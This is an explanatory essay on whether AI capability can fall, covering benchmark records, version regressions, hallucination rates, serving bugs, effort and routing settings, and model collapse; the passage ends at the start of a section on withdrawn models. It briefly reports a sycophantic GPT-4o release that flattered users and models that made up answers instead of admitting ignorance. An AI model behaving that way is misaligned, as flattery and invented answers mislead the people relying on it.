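# Whether AI capability can go backwards, and what could cause it

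## What it would mean for AI capability to fall

Modern AI systems run on neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. Developers set these strengths through training, in which a computer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, and adjusts the strengths each time the output is wrong. The final strengths, called the model's weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This chip time is called compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

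Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference, or serving. It also uses compute, and more than it did a few years ago, because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and companies that build products on a model pay by the token.

The model is only one part of the product. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access, and input and output filters, and OpenAI can change any of these without changing the product's name. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, so customers depend on the company to keep running it.

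Researchers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which models tend to do better on these tests than in practical work. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a trial of six models on the everyday tasks of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models that then led its benchmark-based index. Scores are still the best continuous record of capability, but they can fall without a model becoming less useful, and a model can become less useful without its scores falling.

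### The claim that AI only improves

A popular saying holds that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar claim about adoption. It reports that 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and that 62% of programmers in a Stack Overflow survey coded with AI. "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be," the group wrote. It made the same remark about a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

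All of these figures measure how much people use AI, not how capable the models are. The remark is also a forecast, since a survey share describes one moment and could be lower next year. The group argues that general-purpose models fit easily into almost any job, that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. These are pretty good reasons to expect use to grow, but a recession or a steep price rise could still interrupt that growth.

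The claim that ability will not fall has firmer support, because a file of weights does not wear out. Even pessimists tend to accept it. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, describes two futures that he thought equally worth taking seriously. In the gloomier one, training data, compute or money runs out after a year or two and ability levels off, while models keep getting cheaper and faster. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which range from stagnation to acceleration and do not include a decline.

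Carlini uses NASA's history to illustrate a plateau in AI, but it also shows how a capability can be lost. NASA's share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and fourfold again in the next four, then halved within about five years and never recovered. Twelve men walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and Carlini wrote in 2025 that nobody had gone back. The US could land a person on the Moon in 1972 but not in 1980, even though the engineering was still sound. A model's weights are much easier to preserve than a space programme, but running the model still takes chips, electricity and staff, and somebody has to pay for them.

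### Five quantities

"AI capability" in the popular saying could mean any of five things, and they need not move together.

*Best existing capability* is the ability of the strongest model anyone holds, released or not. It is the hardest of the five to lower, because everyone with a copy of the weights would have to lose it, destroy it or lose the means to run it. It is also the hardest to observe, because public charts would not show the loss of a laboratory's best unreleased model. Even a release may not allow outside testing. Anthropic sells its top model to the public as Claude Fable and offers it to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* quotes the company describing the two as one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Outside evaluators could not test Mythos 5 when it appeared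 in June 2026.

*Best available capability* is the ability of the strongest model the public can use on a given day. It drops when a developer or government withdraws the leading model and no equally capable one remains available. This happened in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch. Anthropic later restored it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that "the world was briefly smarter, and now it is again stupider". Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so best existing capability did not change.

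*Capability per dollar* is the level of performance that a fixed sum buys. It would fall if the lowest price at which anyone sells work of a given standard rose. Token prices are an unreliable guide, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another on the same task. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks commercial models, found that it cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its token charges by 75%. Fable 5.1 also scored 66 on the firm's index, against 62 for Fable 5. A customer content with a score of 62 lost nothing so long as Fable 5 stayed on sale at its old price. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, that customer would have had to pay more or accept lower performance.

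List prices for the top models fell again that autumn. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's standard token prices were 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also claimed, based on its own measurements, that the new model scored higher than the older one on one test of professional work at under a third of the cost.

*Quality as served* is how well a named product performs for its users from one month to the next. A developer can make a product worse without touching the model's weights, by changing its filters, routing rules, hidden instructions or limits on how long the model may think. For example, the public version of Fable 5 had a filter that passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly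 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. A stricter filter would have raised that share and made the product worse, so a user could have got a worse answer to the same question than a few months earlier.

*Volume of use* is how much AI is running in products and at work, and the AI Futures remark is about this quantity. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading systems each week at 700 million or more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay the AI Futures Project was answering, pointed to a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The number of users could hold steady while hours of use fell by half. Customers might cut back because of cost, a scandal or a new law, even if the models were as good as before.

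### Slowing, standing still and falling

AI capability falls only when a later score is lower than an earlier one. Much of the talk about AI "going backwards" is about slower progress instead. If a score rises 14 points one year and 6 the next, the models are still improving, but more slowly. If the score doesn't change, progress has stopped, but the best model is still as good as it was the year before.

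When growth is fast, a slowdown is easy to mistake for a fall. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of task they can handle (explained below). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If a model can handle 12-hour tasks, its successor a year later would handle 120-hour tasks with tenfold growth, or 36-hour tasks with threefold growth. An investor who had paid for 120 hours would be badly disappointed with 36, even though the new model could handle tasks three times as long as the old one could.

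AI progress has had one clear near-standstill in recent years. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, held the top score on Epoch's index for fifty weeks, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 of a point in February 2024. Many companies released models during that time, nearly all of them weaker than GPT-4. AI therefore improved a lot over that period if measured by the typical new release, but hardly at all if measured by the best model.

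### The running maximum

Charts of AI progress usually plot records. A record series is a running maximum, the highest value reached so far. In symbols, if *s(u)* is the score of the model released at time *u*, the record at time *t* is

R(t) = max { s(u) : u ≤ t }.

Each release adds a number to the set on the right and nothing ever leaves it, so R cannot fall. This follows from the definition and would be true even of a technology that was getting worse.

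Suppose four models, A to D, come out one after another and score 60, 72, 68 and 75.

| Release | Score | Record | Best available if B stays on sale | Best available if B goes when C arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| C | 68 | 72 | 72 | 68 |
| D | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Model C is worse than B, but the record column doesn't show this. If B's developer withdraws it on the day C arrives, the best score available to the public drops from 72 to 68 and stays there until D comes out. The record stays at 72, and so does the best existing capability, as long as the developer keeps B's weights. If the developer deletes them, the strongest model anyone holds is C at 68, but the record is still 72.

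Records have a second bias, which comes from luck. Every score carries some measurement error, and the top-scoring model is more likely than the others to have had a lucky draw. If ten models of exactly equal ability were each measured with an error whose standard deviation is 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 3 points above the truth, so a chart of records would climb by about that much without any progress. Epoch's margins of error for the strongest models of 2026 are roughly this size. That is small compared with the rise since 2023, but large enough that a new record of half a point means very little.

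### What the records show

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near 100%, and different models have been tested on different benchmarks. The index handles both problems with item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a statistical fit that places the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if it was never tested on easy ones. The units are arbitrary, and the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of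 the task length that METR measures.

Epoch AI published the full list of scores as they stood on 1 September 2026. These are some of the record holders:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
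| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record holders among reasoning models, from September 2024 onwards, and another to those among earlier models. The first rises 14 points a year and the second 6. By the rule of thumb above, 14 points is nearly three doublings, or about a sevenfold gain in task length per year. Using an earlier edition of the data, Epoch AI placed the change of pace in April 2024, and it found a similar but smaller change in METR's figures in October 2024. The lines are fitted to 23 record-setting models and leave out the more than a hundred others in the list. Because a record can only rise, the lines could not have sloped downwards.

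The gaps between records are more informative. No model beat Fable 5 between 9 June and the end of August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both came out in July and scored about a point lower. By 27 August Epoch's line stood at 165.0 and the best model at 162.5, which was low but within the range Epoch had allowed for. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Lee scored at 166, slightly above the line, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The newest figure is second-hand. Globaia, a website that republishes the index, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Hong confirms that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led at that point. If 174 is right, the top score rose 8 points in about ten weeks that autumn, so the summer lull was weak evidence of a ceiling.

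A single overall score can also miss a decline in a particular skill. Lee reports that Astra led the general index in September but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.1 then, the best software engineering score available could have fallen by up to 3 points while the best overall score stayed at 166.

METR's measure has the advantage of a unit that is easy to interpret, human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. As Donahue (2026) points out in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon can do work that would take a person about 12 hours, and may finish it much sooner. These horizons also form a series of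 records. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

### Flagships that scored below their predecessors

Seeing a fall requires comparing successive versions of the same product. Epoch's list has several pairs in which the later version did worse.

| Earlier version | Index | Later version | Index | Change |
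|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 | −4.3 |
| Claude 2 | 119.5 | Claude 2.1 | 118.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 143.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149.2 | −2.9 |

None of these is a proven decline. For four of the pairs, Epoch publishes a 90% interval for both versions, and the intervals overlap each time. GPT-5 has no interval because it anchors the scale, but its score of 150 lies within the interval for GPT-5.1. With this many releases and errors of a few points, some successors would score lower by chance alone, but overlapping intervals do not show that two models were equal. If the GPT-4 drop was real, it was large, since 4.3 points would correspond to losing almost half the time horizon. OpenAI's models did not pass the March 2023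 score until a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The other four drops were short. Google released a better Gemini 2.5 Pro within a month of the May version, OpenAI followed GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 in four weeks, and xAI's next main release, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026 and scored 153.9.

So a flagship model can probably be a little worse than the one before it, and competition has usually closed the gap within weeks or months. The index covers only dated releases, so it does not show whether a product gets worse between them.

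### Scores that fall while the model stays the same

Some apparent falls in capability come from changes in how it is measured. Epoch fits all its models and benchmarks together, so each new result can shift scores for models nobody has retested, and scores can be safely compared only within one edition of its index. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in one edition and 153.06 in that of 1 September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 161.1 in the September edition to 162 in Lee's article days later. Globaia starts its series with GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September list has it at 126. The difference could come from a later refit, or 122 could be the score of the June 2023 version, entered under the wrong date.

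METR's figures have moved further. In January 2026 it replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4, although the model had not changed, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20. METR (2026) attributed most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

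In March 2026 METR published a correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12 by April, a cut of 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 held the record at the time, so the record fell too. The record is a running maximum, so it can fall only when past values are revised.

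METR's measure can also miss a real fall. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current test set has too few tasks that long. If one model's true horizon were 40 hours and its successor's were 25, METR could report little more than "at least 16 hours" for both.

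## New versions and updates that performed worse

On Epoch's index, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4.3 points lower than the March version, a gap that measurement error could explain. That summer, three researchers compared the two versions on much narrower tasks and found differences far too large to be measurement error. Their study started an argument over whether the model had lost an ability or only stopped using it.

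### Retraining that costs a skill

A model gains most of its ability in pre-training, the long first stage of training. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model answers, including its tone, its formatting and what it refuses. Because fine-tuning is cheap, developers repeat it regularly, and a round meant to improve one kind of answer can make another worse.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put identical questions to the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI was then selling through its API, the interface that lets other software query a model. In the best-known test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to reason step by step before answering. Half the numbers were prime. In another test, they asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the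 sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as given | 52% | 10% |
| Same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
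| Multi-step questions using Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Visual puzzles | about 25% | 27.4% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called 99.7% of the numbers composite. Reasoning had raised the March version's score from 59.6% to 84.0% on primes and from 27.0% to 83.6% on happy numbers. Without the instruction to reason, the two versions were much closer, and the June version was slightly ahead on happy numbers.

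Some of the other large changes came from formatting. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the website that judged the answers could not run the code with them. When the marks were removed, the June code was better than the March code. The huge gain on Wikipedia questions has a similar cause. The March version often found the right answer but did not write it in the format the test software expected.

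In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that GPT-4 had lost any ability. They distinguished capability, which is what a model can do, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning changes behaviour easily, but they expected capability to stay much the same. They also found that the first version of the study was flawed because it tested the models only on prime numbers. When they tried 500 composites, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In the transcripts, the March version listed the divisors to check and then gave an answer without doing any division.

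The later version of the study includes 500 composites, which partly answers this objection. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on it, and the March version scored 84%. The two tests probably disagree because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not pass by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites in that range, about 95% of which have such a factor. So the March version could apparently spot easy composites but not hard ones, while the June version gave the same answer to nearly everything.

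When an update stops a prompt from working, people who relied on it lose something even if a different prompt would recover the ability. In lecture slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) accepted that users needed "slightly different prompts". A company that has built a product on the model may have to rewrite and retest its software. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that when behaviour changes unannounced, "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving".

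Best existing capability did not fall, since OpenAI still had the March version. Best available capability did not fall either while the company kept selling that version. But OpenAI kept old versions on sale for only a few months at a time, and none of its models passed the March version's score on Epoch's index until April 2024. The decline in quality as served was therefore temporary, but for some uses it may have lasted most of a year.

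Developers can undo a bad update much faster when they recognise it. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5, the company rolled that version back and changed the hidden instructions of its replacement.

### Models that answer more and get more wrong

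A new model can also be better overall but worse in an important way. OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. METR tested early versions and found them more capable than any other public model at working on their own. But according to the system card, o3 gave false answers twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that the models answered from memory.

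| Model | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both published rates are percentages of all questions, because o1's figures don't make sense otherwise. On that assumption, o1 declined to answer more than a third of the questions, while o3 answered nearly all of them. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, o1 is the better model. If the harm is less than about 70% of the benefit (12 divided by 17), o3 is better.

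OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it produces more true claims and more false ones, but that the cause needed more research. It expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the gap between the two larger models was much smaller: o3 gave false answers to 51% of the questions and o1 to 44%.

Four months later OpenAI released GPT-5, whose reasoning version replaced o3. On SimpleQA without web access, the reasoning version gave false answers 40% of the time, against 46% for the version of o3 then in use. The improvement was much larger when the models could search the web. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims with an error was 65% lower than for o3. OpenAI had a model grade the claims, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time. On three sets of open-ended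 questions, 0.7% to 1.0% of GPT-5's claims contained errors, against 4.5% to 5.7% of o3's, according to a chart from OpenAI.

Models kept guessing for longer on questions they answered from memory. Artificial Analysis tests this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a "hallucination rate" of 92% in 2026. The newsletter writer karozieminski explains that this is the share of questions on which a model made something up instead of admitting ignorance, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% and answered 57% of questions correctly, then the highest accuracy on record, so it gave a false answer to about 37% of all questions. If the PersonQA results also counted only the questions each model failed to answer correctly, they would be 30% for o1 and 80% for o3.

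GPT-6 Astra lowered the rate to 51% in September 2026 and gained 4 points of accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. The Next Web (2026) reports a drop from 12.2% to 4.2%, evidently on another measure. The questions differ from test to test, so any comparison with o1 is rough. It seems that OpenAI's models became more willing to guess in 2025 and that the company had undone only part of this change by autumn 2026. The change also came with more correct answers, which most users probably preferred.

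Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, a coding test (68% against 72%), and on GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks drawn from 44 occupations, where it was about 45 Elo points behind. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point deficit means winning about 44% of them. Astra took 24 steps per task on GDPval-AA and Sol took 45, so Astra's lower score may be partly the result of doing less work. Sol was still on sale, so customers who preferred its results could keep using it.

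### Faults in the machinery

The best-documented faults in the systems that run AI models date from August and September 2025, when users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software.

| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed |
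|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, and by 18 September on all platforms |
| Out-of-place words and characters | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Software dropped the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September, and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents, and those servers gave worse answers. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request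 went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. The fault affected a much smaller share of requests made through Amazon or Google, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

The other two faults arose in the last step of producing text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its Google chips, and an optimisation meant to speed them up sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. A few people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

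Anthropic had noticed the fault with dropped tokens in December 2024 and put in a workaround. The model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the software that prepares code for Google's chips moved some of the steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Parts of the calculation then produced different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped. In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code, believed that they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut that finds the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain combinations of model and number of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation and accepted a small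 loss of efficiency.

The company gave several reasons for taking so long. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. If misrouted requests scored 10 points lower and made up 0.8% of the total, the average score over all requests would fall by only 0.08 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. But a user who sent 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. User complaints can therefore be a better early warning than test scores.

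The faults were temporary. According to status notices collected by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), one affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours, and another affected a small share of Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month. Claude's weights stayed the same throughout, so the best existing capability did not change.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again in 2026, and this time part of the cause was a deliberate decision. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software that decides what instructions, history and settings the model gets with each request.

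On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, and at the high setting it sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

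The second problem was a bug that began on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer back to why it made a change. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to save money and time. Instead the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made requests more expensive, which probably explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too soon. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

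When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it also added an instruction telling the model to keep its messages very short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found that the instruction lowered scores by 3% on one of them. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Many users had suspected a different cause. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a theory that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to control costs or to free computing power for its Mythos model. Anthropic denied this. According to Fortune (2026), some paying customers of Anthropic's other products could not change the effort setting. Ten days later, Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". After Anthropic published its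 account, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not to blame.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This fits its account, in which the weights did not change and customers who used the API directly were unaffected. But it had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed and lower token use, and this was hard for Claude Code users to tell apart from a weaker model. The evidence about motive comes almost entirely from the company, because outsiders could confirm that the product had become worse but could not see whether a shortage of compute influenced the decision. By Anthropic's dates, at least one of the three problems was present on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, though tests through the API would not have detected them.

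### Lower effort and smaller models

Companies will keep having reasons to choose lower effort because it saves a lot of money. When Artificial Analysis ran its index with GPT-6 Astra at each effort level, the cost per task rose from $0.82 at the lowest to $3.26 at the highest, and scores rose with cost. A provider could cut its bill by three quarters by switching from the highest level to the lowest without changing models, but its users would get worse answers on the harder tasks.

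Automatic routing has a similar effect. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, according to the kind of conversation, its difficulty and any explicit request to think hard. A user who reached a usage limit got a "mini" version of the same model. OpenAI published scores for these versions on SimpleQA, without web access:

| GPT-5 version | Correct | False |
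|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 55% | 40% |
| Fast | 46% | 47% |
| Reasoning, mini | 22% | 26% |

On questions like these, a user who switched from the reasoning model to its mini version would get fewer than half as many correct answers, but also fewer false ones, because the mini version declined to answer more often. OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on signals such as measured correctness and users' preferences, so the router's choices may improve. They could also shift towards cheaper models, and users would have trouble noticing.

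A product name does not always identify a single model either. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) described an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the company's coding tool, Codex, kept using the July version under the same name. OpenAI distinguished the two only by month, so colleagues comparing their experiences of GPT-5.6 Sol that August could have been discussing different models.

Quality lost through effort settings or routing is easy to restore, since the company only has to change a setting. But a company that is short of compute could leave the lower setting in place for years. It would still have its strongest model, though fewer people would be able to use it.

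### Training on AI-written text

The remaining cause is AI-generated training data. Web pages contain more and more text written by AI, and developers also train on model-generated text, called synthetic data, because their demand for training text is growing faster than the supply. If each model learns from the previous one's output, errors can build up over generations, which researchers call model collapse.

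A simple example shows how it happens. Take a quantity that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Variance measures how widely values spread around the mean. Draw n samples, and fit a new bell curve to them by the standard method, which uses the samples' own average x̄ and their average squared distance from it. The fitted variance tends to come out too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

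Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

On average the first term on the right is nσ² and the second is σ², which leaves (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives an expected variance of σ²(1 − 1/n). Now throw the original samples away, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again. The same shrinkage applies each time, so after k generations the expected variance is

σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ.

After 100 generations with a sample of 100 in each, the variance averages 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. A few runs in which the variance stays high raise this average, and half of all runs end with less than about 13%. The centre of the curve also moves, because each generation inherits the sampling error of the last. After 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started. Rare values disappear first, since a sample of 100 seldom contains them and the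 next curve makes them rarer still.

Dividing by n − 1 corrects the formula but does not solve the problem. The average variance stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the general process as a random walk of the model's parameters, and finds that biased estimates, such as the uncorrected variance, speed up the collapse. Larger samples slow it. If the sample size in the example doubled every generation, the total expected loss of variance would be only about 2%.

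Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. In their set-up, as described in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), each generation of a model trains on data from the previous one, and the models gradually lose information about the real data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines "total collapse", the extreme case for language models, as a model that ends up producing one token and nothing else.

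Developers are unlikely to train this way, because they would have to discard their human-written text at every step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the collapse no longer occurred. In the bell curve example, this works because each generation loses less variance than the one before. If every generation adds n = 100 samples to the pool and fits the curve to the whole pool, the expected fraction of the variance lost in generation k is 1/(nk²) instead of 1/n. These losses shrink so quickly that about 98% of the variance survives however many generations follow.

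Later work has qualified this result. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, a model trained on an accumulating pool still ends up worse than one trained on real data alone, because synthetic text makes up a growing share of the pool. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse or only delays it, and that some find collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, that even a small synthetic share can cause it, and that a high enough proportion of real data is critical to stability. Besides small samples, it names two sources of error that the bell-curve example leaves out: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best fit.

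Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists four things researchers have meant by it: error that grows without limit, output that narrows to a few kinds, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. A method that keeps error within limits may still leave a model somewhat worse than it would have been with human text alone. For frontier developers, this smaller loss matters more than unlimited error, because they can keep their old data but may find it harder each year to add clean new text.

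So far there is little sign that AI-written text in training data has made frontier models worse. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 36 points between March 2023 and June 2026, while such text was spreading across the web. This score is a record, so it could not have fallen, but it could have stopped rising. Polluted data may already be slowing progress a little, which is hard to rule out because nobody can observe how good the models would have been with cleaner text.

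This may be the hardest of these causes to reverse, because developers cannot always tell whether a person wrote a given text on the web. But it affects only future models. A developer whose new model came out worse would still have the old weights and data, and could keep selling the previous model while trying again.

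## Models withdrawn, withheld or delayed

A developer can also stop selling a good model. It keeps the weights, so best existing capability does not change, and the effect on best available capability depends on what else is on sale. In symbols, best available capability at time t is

A(t) = max { s(i) : the public can use model i at time t }.

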